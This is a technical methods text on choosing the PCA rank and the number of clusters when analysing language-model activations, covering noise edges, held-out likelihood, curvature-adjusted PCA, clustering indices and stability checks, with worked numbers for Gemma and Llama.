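A direction that reflects chance patterns in one sample should hold little variance in another. An analyst can therefore fit local PCA to one set of points and measure the variance of new points along each direction. For the running example at a radius of 0.5, the spiked model predicts:

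| Direction | Variance in the fitted points | Variance in new points |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first ten | 0.0229 | 0.0197 |
| Eleventh | 0.0039 | 0.0007 |
| Twelfth | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |

The eleventh and twelfth directions look almost the same in the fitted points but differ in the new points, which gives 11 dimensions. This test requires another thousand or so points from the same region. If the analyst has only the 977 points, half must be used for fitting and half for testing. The eleventh direction's value in the test half is then 0.00044, too close to the noise level to count.

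The total reconstruction error on new points is less useful for choosing the rank R. Any extra direction, even a random one, removes part of the error, so the error keeps falling as R increases. The analyst has to look for the rank beyond which adding another direction reduces the error no more than adding a random one would.

Held-out likelihood, the probability density that a fitted model assigns to new points, peaks at a particular number of directions R. A suitable model is a Gaussian whose variances are the PCA eigenvalues along the R chosen directions and a single noise variance along all others. If the eleventh direction is included, the model assigns it a variance of 0.0039, but new points have a variance of only 0.0007 along it. This mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.4 per point, so the best rank is 10. At a radius of 0.6, the fitted and held-out variances nearly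 agree, and including the direction improves the likelihood.

The table collects the results for three radii, treating the ten tangent eigenvalues as equal:

| Rule | r = 0.4, k = 105 | r = 0.5, k = 977 | r = 0.6, k = 6,047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of variance | 90 | 730 | 2,340 |
| 5% of the largest eigenvalue | 104 | 660 | 11 |
| Participation ratio | 96 | 395 | 358 |
| Largest gap, ignoring zeros | 10 | 10 | 10 |
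| Noise edge | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Gavish and Donoho's cut | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Parallel analysis after rotation | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Held-out likelihood | 10 | 10 | 11 |

### Why a better neighbourhood can show an extra dimension

The noise edge gives the correct local dimension at a radius of 0.4, where the estimated subspace is poor. At 0.5 and 0.6 the estimated subspace is much better, but the noise edge gives one dimension too many. This happens because a larger radius includes more points, which make both the tangent directions and the curvature easier to detect.

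PCA can detect the curved direction only if s, here the curvature variance divided by the noise variance, exceeds √g:

| Radius | s of the curved direction | Threshold √g | Dimensions above the noise edge | Error of the tangent subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 6.25 | 10 | 48° |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.05 | 11 | 16° |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.82 | 11 | 5° |

The two quantities are equal at a radius of about 0.48, where the neighbourhood holds about 620 points. Just above that radius, the eleventh direction is detectable but its estimate is inaccurate. The estimate is 61 degrees from the true normal direction at a radius of 0.5, and 19 degrees from it at 0.6.

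The points do vary along the eleventh direction, but it isn't a tangent direction, because a point's first ten coordinates determine its height along it. An analyst estimating the tangent space should keep ten directions, but one describing where the points lie may prefer eleven.

Noise inflates the eigenvalues of small neighbourhoods, so how an eigenvalue grows with the radius is not enough to tell what kind of direction it corresponds to. Between radii of 0.5 and 0.6, the eleventh eigenvalue falls from 0.0039 to 0.0033, even though the true variance from curvature doubles. The growth test therefore requires eigenvalues corrected for noise, or variances measured on new points.

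### Correcting for curvature

*CA-PCA* (Gilbert and O'Neill, 2023) accounts for curvature when estimating dimension. It builds on an earlier test for flat data. If points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, their covariance matrix has d eigenvalues of 1/(d + 2), and the rest are zero. The test divides the observed eigenvalues by the squared radius of the neighbourhood and selects the d whose expected eigenvalues are closest to the result. Unlike the 5% rule, the test needs no threshold.

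On a curved surface, some of the variance moves from the tangent directions into the normal ones. Gilbert and O'Neill's method, curvature-adjusted PCA, tries to put it back before making the comparison. For each candidate d, it adds the following amount to each of the d largest eigenvalues:

(3d + 4) / (d(d + 4)) × the sum of the remaining eigenvalues

They illustrate the method with points in a plane whose rescaled eigenvalues are 0.21 and 0.15. For d = 2, the ideal values are 0.25 and 0.25, and the distance from them is √(0.04² + 0.10²), or 0.108. For d = 1, the method adds 7/5 × 0.15 to the first eigenvalue, which gives 0.42. The ideal value is 1/3, so the distance is 0.087. Because this distance is smaller, the correction on its own would choose one dimension.

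A curve would have to bend very sharply within the neighbourhood to produce a second eigenvalue as large as 0.15, but the correction is valid only for mild bending. Gilbert and O'Neill therefore add a penalty of twice the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. For d = 1, the total becomes 0.087 + 0.30 = 0.387. For d = 2, no eigenvalues remain, so the total stays at 0.108. This is the lower of the two, so the estimated dimension is two.

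The correction is partly guesswork. Its size depends on whether the surface bends the same way in all tangent directions, and Gilbert and O'Neill assume that the signs of the curvatures are random. They then double the result to allow for a term that is hard to compute. The bowl in the running example violates the assumption about signs because it bends the same way in all ten directions. Without noise, the method still gives 10 at a radius of 0.5, but so does the uncorrected test.

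With all 4,096 noisy coordinates, the penalty becomes the main problem because leaving out any noise direction adds its eigenvalue to the penalty. The method would therefore count all 976 available directions. It is useful for distinguishing curvature from dimension once the noise is small, but unsuitable for removing the noise.

### How the estimators compare in tests

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight dimension estimators on 18 artificial surfaces, with 100 random samples for each setting. For local PCA, they used the 5% rule and averaged the estimates over all neighbourhoods. They chose the neighbourhood size separately for each sample by looking for a range in which the estimates changed little.

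Two of the other estimators use only distances. TwoNN uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. If the data evenly fill a flat d-dimensional space, this ratio is less than μ with probability 1 − μ^(−d), so fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of d. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel uses the distances to all k neighbours. It divides the farthest distance by each distance, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average.

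The table gives average estimates for part of the comparison. The artificial samples have 2,000 points, and each sphere lies in a space with twice its dimension.

| Data | Expected dimension | 5% rule | Curvature-adjusted PCA | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Sphere | 20 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| Sphere, uneven density | 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
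| Sphere, noise of 0.1 per coordinate | 10 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Photographs of a sculpted face | 3 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Handwritten ones | 8 to 11 | 15.4 | 84.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Recordings of spoken letters | 16 to 22 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 9.1 | 14.3 |

On clean, evenly sampled surfaces, the 5% rule, which many earlier comparisons left out, often beat most of the alternatives. The curvature correction helped most when points were scarce. For a three-dimensional surface that bends throughout six-dimensional space, the average estimate from 500 points was 5.8 dimensions with the 5% rule and 3.2 with the correction. With 2,000 points, the averages were 3.1 and 3.0.

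Noise reversed the ranking, and collecting more points did not help. For the noisy ten-dimensional sphere, the 5% rule gave an estimate of 13.3 with 500 points and 14.6 with 2,000. Of the four estimators in the table, maximum likelihood came closest to the true dimension with 2,000 points, but probably because its usual underestimate offset the effect of the noise.

The expected dimensions of the real data are also less certain than those of the spheres. Researchers expect three for the face photographs, for instance, because two camera angles and the lighting varied. But the PCA methods overestimated the dimensions by so much that this uncertainty hardly matters. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux attribute the overestimates to the accumulation of many small eigenvalues. The same thing happens in the running example, which has 4,096 coordinates, as the photographs do.

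They nevertheless recommend curvature-adjusted PCA and TwoNN as defaults, but warn that curvature-adjusted PCA may overestimate the dimension when a surface curves through a high-dimensional space. For activations, the warning seems more relevant than the recommendation, because curvature-adjusted PCA had the largest error of the four estimators on all three real data sets.

Distance-based estimators are a useful cross-check, but noise affects them too. In the running example, increasing the radius from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the number of points by 58 and the observed distance by only 1.08. If noise shifted all squared distances equally, the estimated dimension would be log 58 / log 1.08, or about 53. Doimo notes that TwoNN can measure dimension at scales larger than the noise if the analyst thins out the data, which moves the two nearest neighbours farther away. His own estimator reaches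 those scales without discarding any data, which makes its estimates more stable.

### How Shafran and colleagues set the rank

Shafran and colleagues used one rank for all regions instead of estimating a dimension for each. In their large models of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, they set it to 10, as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping the training manageable. With 32,000 regions and 4,096 coordinates, the centres and directions take about 1.4 billion numbers at rank 10 and would take 6.7 billion at rank 50. They also describe the uniform rank as a conservative choice that helps avoid poorly determined directions.

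On ten million activations from Wikipedia, replacing each activation with its nearest K-means centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture of factor analysers with the same number of regions. Adding ten directions per region therefore removed roughly a quarter to a third of the error. The rest could be noise or further structure, but it is unclear which because Shafran and colleagues did not vary the rank at this scale.

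They did vary the rank on the smaller benchmarks for locating variables. For facts about places, they tried ranks of 10 and 20 with 25 and 50 regions. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, they tried ranks of 25 and 50 with 100 and 250 regions. They conclude that the facts about places need a much lower rank, which is plausible because the region centres alone were enough for those facts on Gemma-2-2B. But the ranges for the two tasks don't overlap, and the reported scores are only for the best combination of settings, so the results don't show how performance changes with rank.

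These ranks are better read as limits on the model's size than as measurements of the activations' local dimension. They also apply to factor analysis, which fits a separate noise variance for each coordinate, so a coordinate with a lot of independent noise is less likely to take up one of the ten directions than it would be in PCA.

### One rank or a rank for each region

Using one rank everywhere makes regions easier to compare. When ranks differ, principal angles leave some directions in the larger subspace unmatched, and reconstruction errors differ partly because of rank. Singer and Wu need equal ranks to align the subspaces of neighbouring points, so they estimate the dimension at every point and use the median for all of them. A few outlying estimates affect the median less than they would the mean.

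A common rank works less well when the regions differ in dimension. Shafran and colleagues found both narrow regions built around a single token and broad ones covering a whole theme, and there is no obvious reason for the two kinds to have the same number of dimensions. If three-quarters of the regions had five dimensions and the rest had twenty, the median would be five, and using it as the common rank would drop fifteen directions from every larger region.

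Choosing too low a rank also makes a subspace unstable. If the analyst kept only eight of the ten equal tangent directions in the running example, chance would largely determine which eight-dimensional part of the tangent space PCA returned. The split-half angles would then be large even with plenty of data.

A rank that is slightly too high harms reconstruction much less than one that is slightly too low. At a radius of 0.5, leaving out one tangent direction loses about fifty times as much variance in new points as one extra noise direction would add. The extra direction matters more to someone who wants to interpret it or steer along it, because it can appear to have a meaning that disappears in the next sample.

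Rank estimates for separate regions depend partly on how many points each region contains, because the noise edge falls as the number of points rises. A region with 10,000 activations can show more dimensions than one with 500 even if both have the same structure. An analyst can avoid this by drawing the same number of points from every region before estimating the ranks. A region that accidentally merges two groups may still show an extra dimension, so unusually high ranks are worth checking for this.

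If most of the rank estimates fall within one or two of each other, using a single rank near the upper end of that range for all regions loses little. If they differ widely, letting the rank vary is better, and regions should be compared using only as many leading directions as the smaller subspace has. In activations with thousands of noisy coordinates, the noise edge and held-out likelihood are better ways to estimate rank than a share of explained variance.

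## Picking the number of clusters

The average cluster holds n/K points, so choosing K is another way to trade curvature error against noise error. Most published rules for choosing K are designed instead to find how many distinct groups the data contain. On a surface with no groups, such as the running example, these rules can give anything from one cluster to thousands.

### K as a neighbourhood size

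If K clusters of equal volume fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, each has a radius of about K^(−1/d). In the running example d is 10 and n is a million, which gives:

| Clusters K | Points per cluster | Radius | Error of the tangent subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 4° |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 16° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.40 | 49° |

The values in the last column come from the spiked model, so they include only the error from noise. They are also based on approximating the clusters as balls, although balls can't fill a space without gaps and real clusters are less regular.

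Using ten times as many clusters shrinks the radius by only a fifth but leaves each cluster with a tenth of the points. Halving the radius would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many clusters. The box-counting dimension uses the same relation in reverse. Medina and colleagues define it as the limit of ln v(r) / ln(1/r) as r shrinks, where v(r) is the smallest number of boxes of size r that cover the data.

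*Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) gives rates at which reconstruction error falls as the number of clusters K grows. When K is large, the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre falls in proportion to K^(−2/d), where d is the dimension of the manifold. With d = 10, ten times as many clusters leave 63% of the error. If each cluster has a d-dimensional flat instead of a single centre, the paper's rate is K^(−4/d), which leaves 40%.

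Cluster sizes also vary around the average. In the theory behind these rates, the best centres are packed more closely where the data is denser, but not quite in proportion to the density. With d = 10, clusters where the data is ten times as dense contain about 1.5 times as many points. K-means on such a surface therefore behaves much like using a fixed number of neighbours, rather than a fixed radius.

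### Counting groups or covering a surface

K has a true value if the data consist of separate groups, but if they form one continuous surface, K is only the number of flat pieces used to cover it. More data support more pieces. In the K-means analysis of Canas and colleagues, the K that gives the best error bound grows as n^(5/12) when d is 10, so with a hundred times more data it would be about seven times larger.

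In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) found activations that seemed to vary continuously rather than form separate clusters, in a network that decodes radio signals. They used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense areas and leaves the remaining points unclustered. With one group of settings, it left 59% to 97% of the samples unclustered. When they tuned it to leave out as few as possible, nearly all the samples fell into one large cluster, and two scores of cluster quality were close to zero. A two-dimensional map of the same data showed a continuous path along which the signal-to-noise ratio changed. Such maps can distort the data, but the path is consistent with the low scores and with how receivers adapt gradually to signal quality.

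HDBSCAN doesn't take K as an input, but the user still has to choose a minimum cluster size. In experiments by Tuononen and colleagues, the number of clusters depended on that size. With the minimum fixed at 5, the number of clusters rose as they added samples.

Even when real groups exist, more than one K can be reasonable. In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) generated a data set from 25 blobs, some of them touching. Eight clusters gave the largest improvement over that expected from structureless data, because the distant blobs separated at that point. Twenty-one clusters separated all the blobs that didn't touch, and 25 recovered every blob.

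### What the common indices measure

Five indices are in common use:

| Index | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | SSE(K) = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖² | Where does adding clusters stop helping much? |
| Silhouette | average of (b − a) / max(a, b) | Are points closer to their own cluster than to the next one? |
| Gap statistic | E[ln SSE₀(K)] − ln SSE(K) | Does the error fall further than in uniform data? |
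| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | P ln n − 2 ln L | Does the better fit justify the extra parameters? |
| Held-out likelihood | average of ln p(x) over new points | Which model predicts new points best? |

SSE is the sum of squared errors, and c(x) is the centre nearest to x. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. SSE₀ is the SSE for uniform random data, P is the number of parameters, L is the likelihood of the fitted data, and p is the fitted density.

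In the **elbow method**, the analyst plots SSE against K and looks for a bend. SSE falls as K grows in any data set, and Schubert found that the plots look much alike for three clear clusters, uniform data and a single normal distribution. He tried eight formulas for locating the bend automatically. None found the 25 blobs, and all reported four to six clusters in the uniform data. The apparent bend also depends on how the analyst scales the axes and how far the plot extends.

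In the running example, the error per point falls from about 2.49 with one cluster to roughly 1.97 with a hundred, 1.85 with a thousand and 1.75 with ten thousand. These values show no bend as the number of clusters grows. Noise contributes 1.64, which is most of the remaining error, and no sensible number of clusters can remove it.

The **silhouette score** is near 1 for compact, separate clusters and near 0 for clusters that overlap. Noise in many coordinates pushes it towards 0. Suppose two groups differ by 1 in a single coordinate, and all 4,096 coordinates have noise with standard deviation 0.02. The groups are easy to tell apart along that coordinate because they are 50 standard deviations apart. But across all coordinates, two points from the same group are about 1.81 apart and two points from different groups are about 2.07 apart. The silhouette score is then only 0.12, which most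 analysts would take as a sign of little or no structure. Computed on the informative coordinate alone, the score is 0.98.

Elongated clusters cause a different error. For two parallel line segments of length 10 that lie 1 apart, treating each segment as a cluster gives an average silhouette of about 0.07. The wrong division, which cuts both segments in half and groups the left halves together and the right halves together, gives about 0.6. The silhouette also can't be used to detect a single cluster, because b requires a second one. Schubert obtained four clusters for uniform data and three for a single normal distribution.

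SSE falls as K grows even when the data have no clusters, and Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced the gap statistic to correct for this. The analyst generates uniform data over the range of each coordinate, clusters it, and compares its SSE with that of the real data. The usual rule picks the smallest K whose gap is at least the gap at K + 1 minus one standard error.

The uniform reference is a poor match for noisy activations. Over a million points, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 spans a range of about 0.2, and uniform values over that range have about eight times the variance of the noise. In the running example, the reference data are therefore mostly noise. Going from one cluster to a thousand reduces their error by about a sixth, compared with about a quarter for the bowl. The bowl's error falls more because the bowl contains proportionally less noise than the box,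 so the gap grows as if there were clusters. Schubert found that the statistic did not indicate a single cluster even for two-dimensional uniform data, and that its results for harder data sets changed with the random seed.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ln n per parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, and we choose the K with the lowest total. When D is 4,096, a region with a centre and ten directions has about 45,000 parameters. With n at a million, a region of 1,000 points would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 311 per point to offset its penalty. The gain available in the running example is only one or two per point, so the BIC gives K = 1. The derivation of the BIC assumes far more data points than parameters, but here each region has about 45 times as many parameters as points.

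If the model allows only round clusters, elongated groups raise the estimated number of clusters, because several balls fit a long group better than one does. The estimate also depends on the implementation. The BIC in the original X-means algorithm, which adds clusters until the score stops improving, appears to contain an error. When Schubert allowed up to 100 clusters, that version returned 100 for the 25 blobs, while a corrected version returned 25.

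A full Bayesian analysis has the same problem. According to *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025), Chandra and colleagues showed that as the dimension grows, Gaussian mixture models eventually put either all points in one cluster or each point in its own. The proposed remedy is to cluster a small set of hidden variables instead of the raw data.

**Held-out likelihood**, which helps to choose the rank, can also compare models with different K. It accounts for the error in estimating each region from limited data, without a separate penalty formula.

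In the running example, dividing the bowl into 100 regions raises the average log-likelihood by less than 1 because the surface bends less within each region, and by at most another 0.8 because many Gaussians fit an evenly filled ball better than one does. Estimating 100 centres and subspaces lowers it by about 2.3, so a single region predicts new points better than 100 regions do. The index is accurate for prediction, but an analyst who wants the local directions needs more regions than it indicates, because the tangent space near the rim is tilted by up to 63 degrees from the one at the bottom.

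Held-out error for K-means, where the centres alone reconstruct new points, can rise with K. Canas and colleagues explain why using two training points on a sphere in about 100 dimensions. Random points there are nearly perpendicular, so a new point has a squared distance of about 2 from each training point but only 1.5 from their midpoint. A single centre at the midpoint therefore gives a lower error than two centres at the training points. In their simulations on a 19-dimensional sphere, the error on new points fell and then rose as K increased when the training set was small, but fell throughout when it was large.

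For the running example, the noise in each centre adds about 1.64 × K/n to the error on new points. This term grows with K, while the error from approximating the surface by centres falls as K^(−2/d). Their sum is smallest at roughly K = 15,000, with about 67 points per cluster. At that cluster size, the tangent subspaces would be off by more than 50 degrees. The best number of clusters for this surface is therefore about 15,000 if the analyst keeps only the centres, but perhaps only one if the goal is a predictive density.

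Schubert recommends the BIC, the gap statistic or the variance ratio criterion of Caliński and Harabasz over the elbow. The variance ratio criterion is

[(SSE(1) − SSE(K)) / (K − 1)] / [SSE(K) / (n − K)]

This criterion compares the variance explained per added cluster with the variance left over, and it found all 25 blobs. On the bowl, it would be highest at K = 2, the smallest value for which it is defined. Schubert's recommendation is reasonable for low-dimensional data with round clusters, but it doesn't carry over to activations unless the noise is reduced first.

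### K-means and assignment by subspace

K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre and ignores the shape of the clusters. As Schubert points out, it works like a Gaussian mixture in which all clusters are round and the same size. With two clusters, K-means cuts both of the parallel segments in half, because that gives an average squared error of 2.3, while the correct division gives 8.3. Running PCA afterwards can't repair this, because each cluster contains half of each segment and its fitted line runs through the empty space between them.

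K-flats replaces the centres with flat subspaces. It repeats two steps:

1. Assign each point to the flat with the smallest perpendicular distance.
2. Run PCA on the points of each flat, keeping d directions, and use the result as the new flat.

With one direction per flat, the correct division of the segments now has an error of zero, while the wrong one has an error of 0.25. Canas and colleagues also proved better error bounds for K-flats than for K-means. With d = 10, the bound falls as n^(−1/7) for K-flats and as n^(−1/12) for K-means. These bounds assume a smooth surface without noise and apply to the best possible solution, which the algorithm may not find.

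Because a flat extends without limit, K-flats has a weakness that K-means doesn't. If two separate groups lie end to end on the same line, both are at distance zero from it, so K-flats puts them in one cluster. This may be acceptable for reconstruction, but it merges regions that could have different meanings.

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) takes account of both position and shape. The model generates an activation in region j as

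x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + e

where μⱼ is the region's centre, Wⱼ is a matrix with D rows and R columns, z holds R independent standard normal values, and e is Gaussian noise with its own variance in every coordinate. The noise variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ, which Shafran and colleagues share across all regions. The covariance of region j is then Cⱼ = WⱼWⱼᵀ + Ψ, and the density of the whole data set is

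p(x) = Σ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where the sum runs over the K regions, πⱼ is the share of activations that belong to region j, and N is the Gaussian density. The probability that x belongs to region j, called its responsibility, is πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ) / p(x).

Distance along a region's main directions lowers this probability much less than the same distance across them. With one direction per region, an MFA can therefore keep the parallel segments apart and also separate two groups that lie end to end. Rotating the columns of Wⱼ among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so only the subspace they span has a fixed interpretation.

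### Starting points

K-means, K-flats and MFA all improve a starting guess step by step and can stop at a solution far from the best. For K-means, k-means++ picks each new starting centre from the data with probability proportional to its squared distance from the centres already chosen. Canas and colleagues cite a guarantee that the expected error is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the smallest possible. For K = 32,000 that factor is about 99, so it is still worth running the algorithm several times and keeping the best result.

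Noise makes the initial clustering matter more when clusters are small. In a cluster of 100 points, each point contributes 1% of its position, noise included, to the cluster's centre. In the running example, this lowers the point's squared distance to that centre by about 0.035. The squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest of 10,000 randomly placed centres differ by only about 0.03, so many points would stay in whichever cluster they started in.

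Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs from three kinds of starting point. The steps are counted until the log-likelihood nearly stopped changing, and the distances are those between the final centres:

| Start | Training steps | Average distance between centres | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 143.8 | 106.2 |
| K-means centres | 28,008 | 108.3 | 65.4 |
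| Random vectors | 38,880 | 71.9 | 10.3 |

Initializing the MFA with K-means gave the best likelihood, but K-means takes extra time and is harder to scale. Initializing with random vectors often led to poor solutions. Because the result depends on the initialization, the final regions may keep some of K-means' bias towards round clusters, even though the MFA allows elongated ones.

### The effect of K in Gemma and Llama

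The main evidence on K in language models comes from the large rank-10 MFAs of Shafran and colleagues. They trained twelve, one for each of three values of K at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate on their Wikipedia activations, with a sparse autoencoder for comparison:

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | K = 1,000 | K = 8,000 | K = 32,000 |
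|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

In the figures Shafran and colleagues report, all three MFAs had much lower errors than the autoencoder at layer 8 of Llama, and the largest MFA did slightly better than the autoencoder at layer 18 of Gemma. This contradicts their statement that the autoencoders had lower errors in every setting. K-means with 1,000 centres also had an error of 0.007 at layer 8 of Llama. It would be surprising for such a simple method to beat a large autoencoder by a factor of three, so that comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

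They also describe diminishing returns after K = 8,000. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from unequal steps, since K first increases eightfold and then only fourfold. Per doubling of K, the error fell by 7.3% in the first step and 6.1% in the second at layer 22 of Llama, and by 6.6% and 5.5% at layer 6 of Gemma. The improvement slowed clearly only at layer 18 of Gemma, from 4.8% to 2.2%. These errors show no sign of a true number of regions between 1,000 and 32,000.

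The K-means errors give a rough idea of the local dimension. If they followed the K^(−2/d) rate, the decline from 1,000 to 32,000 centres would correspond to a d of about 21 at layer 6 of Gemma, 28 at layer 18, and 26 at layer 22 of Llama. Noise and any part of the error that adding centres can't reduce both slow the decline, which inflates these estimates. They are a reason to try ranks above 10, but not reliable measurements of the local dimension.

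Shafran and colleagues had a language model label samples of regions as broad or narrow. The share of narrow regions rose with K in both Gemma and Llama. In Gemma the balance moved towards narrow regions, while in Llama most regions were still broad at K = 32,000, so the same K gives different levels of detail in different networks. The distinction between broad and narrow seems reliable, because the language model's labels agreed completely with those of three people on a sample of 29 regions.

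As K grew, the directions within regions also changed, and more often separated meanings than grammatical forms. This finding is less certain, because the human annotators agreed much less about directions than about regions.

Steering did not improve consistently with K. The models with 1,000 regions produced the most fluent text at all four layers, scoring 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the models with more regions on a scale from 0 to 2. This is probably because additional regions mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones, which are just as easy to describe and steer towards. For steering, the choice of K therefore depends on how specific the concepts should be.

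Increasing the number of regions also leaves fewer activations for estimating each subspace. At K = 32,000, regions contain about 3,100 activations on average, which is fewer than the 4,096 coordinates in each Llama activation. Under the spiked model, estimating a direction to within about 18 degrees would then require a signal variance roughly 13 times the noise variance, whereas at K = 1,000 a signal variance slightly below the noise variance would be enough. Regions smaller than average need a stronger signal. The reconstruction error can still fall as K increases, because better-placed centres reduce it even when the directions are poorly estimated.

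Trying K = 1 is a useful check on whether multiple regions are needed. In Shafran and colleagues' tests of locating variables, a single factor model of the same rank matched the mixture on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about places. On MCQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the single model scored about 35% on both Gemma and Llama, while the mixture scored 80.2% on Gemma and 70.5% on Llama.

They take the second result as evidence that more complex variables need local structure. But at equal rank the mixture has many more directions in total, and ordinary global PCA scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where it beat the mixture. So a single low-rank subspace is not enough for this variable, but a global method with more directions may be.

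### Choosing K in practice

For a continuous surface, the neighbourhood size should determine K:

1. Find the smallest k that gives acceptable split-half angles, and start with K = n/k. At the bottom of the bowl, a noise error of 10 degrees took about 2,200 points, so K would be about 450.
2. Run K-means from several starting points and keep the solution with the lowest error. If elongated regions are likely, use it as the start for an MFA.
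3. Check the size of every cluster. Merge those with too few points into a neighbour, or leave them out of the analysis of directions.
4. Repeat the main analysis with a much smaller and a much larger K. Doubling K hardly changes the radius when d is high, so a factor of ten in each direction is more informative.

When counting groups, it helps to reduce the noise first and to include K = 1 among the candidates. The gap statistic needs reference data with the same covariance as the activations, and the BIC needs a model that allows elongated clusters. Agreement between indices is only weak support for a value of K, because several indices depend on the same sum of squared errors (SSE). Finding the same groups again in new samples is more convincing, and both resampling and a measure called prediction strength test for this.

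## Checking that the result is stable and beats structureless data

Clustering returns K clusters and local PCA returns R directions for almost any set of points, so getting a result is not evidence that the activations contain those regions and subspaces. Refitting under slightly different conditions shows how much of the result depends on chance, and fitting null data shows what the same procedure produces when there is no such structure.

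### What to change between fits

A clustering can change because of its random start, its sample or its settings. It is best to vary these separately:

1. Keep the data and settings, and refit with about ten random seeds.
2. Split the documents at random into two halves and fit each half separately. Repeat this for several splits.
3. Keep the data and the seed, and change one setting at a time. Reasonable steps are half and double the neighbourhood size k, a tenth and ten times the number of clusters K, and a rank R that is two higher or lower.

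As in the split-half check, each half should consist of whole documents. Suppose one long document produces a cluster of 1,000 activations. Splitting the data by token puts about 500 of them in each half, so the cluster appears in both fits. Splitting by document keeps them all in one half, so the cluster appears in only one fit, which correctly suggests that it reflects little beyond that document.

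*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes other ways to vary the data, such as adding noise or projecting the points onto random low-dimensional spaces. Too large a change, such as taking a very small subsample, may remove the structure, while almost any clustering looks stable if the change is tiny. For instance, two random 80% subsamples share about 80% of their points, so their clusterings agree more than those of two independent samples would.

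### Agreement of membership

To compare two fits, the analyst needs labels from both for the same activations. If the fits used different halves of the data, the analyst can assign every activation to its nearest centre in each fit. The labels are arbitrary, so cluster 5 in one fit may correspond to cluster 212 in the other. The analyst therefore pairs each cluster in one fit with a cluster in the other so that as many activations as possible have matching labels. Standard algorithms find the best pairing in about K³ steps for K clusters. The minimal matching distance is the share of activations whose labels still don't match under that pairing.

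The table compares two runs on twelve activations. Each entry is the number of activations assigned to the row's cluster in the first run and the column's cluster in the second.

| | Run 2: cluster A | Run 2: cluster B | Run 2: cluster C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: cluster 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Run 1: cluster 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Run 1: cluster 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

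The best pairing is 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C. It covers ten of the twelve activations, so the minimal matching distance is 2/12, or 0.17.

The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of activations and needs no matching. Twelve activations form 66 pairs. Each run puts 18 pairs together, six in each cluster. Both runs put 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 of the same pairs together. If the runs were unrelated but had the same cluster sizes, they would share 18 × 18 / 66, or about 4.9 pairs, on average. The index is

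(shared pairs − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs per run − pairs expected by chance)

which gives (12 − 4.9) / (18 − 4.9), or 0.54. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

The correction for chance is essential when K is large. The usual uncorrected measure is the share of pairs that are either together in both runs or apart in both. This share is 82% in the table, but it would be 99.6% for two unrelated clusterings with 450 equal clusters, because almost every pair would be apart in both.

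The adjusted Rand index is a poor way to compare clusterings with different values of K. If a second run split every cluster from the first into ten equal pieces, the two clusterings would be fully compatible, yet the index would be only about 0.18. A better measure is the share of point pairs grouped together in the finer clustering that are also together in the coarser one, which would be 100% in this example.

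### Angles between matched subspaces

Once the clusters are matched, principal angles show whether their subspaces agree. The analyst needs to compare these angles with those between unrelated subspaces. For two random R-dimensional subspaces in D dimensions, the squared cosines of the principal angles average R/D. With R = 10 and D = 4,096, a typical angle is about 87 degrees, and even the smallest is usually about 85 degrees. An angle of 60 degrees between matched subspaces is therefore much smaller than expected by chance, but still too large for the estimate to be reliable.

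That comparison assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations often have most of their variance in far fewer than D directions. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, 32 directions hold most of it. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces within those 32 directions would have a typical angle of 56 degrees. Preprocessing can make the problem worse. The reduced example has only eleven directions, and any two ten-dimensional subspaces of an eleven-dimensional space share at least nine dimensions, so at least nine of the angles between them would be zero even if the data had no structure.

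A more realistic comparison uses the data themselves. The analyst checks whether the angles between the subspaces of matched clusters are clearly smaller than those between the subspaces of unmatched clusters. If they are not, the subspaces may be stable only because every region has the same global directions.

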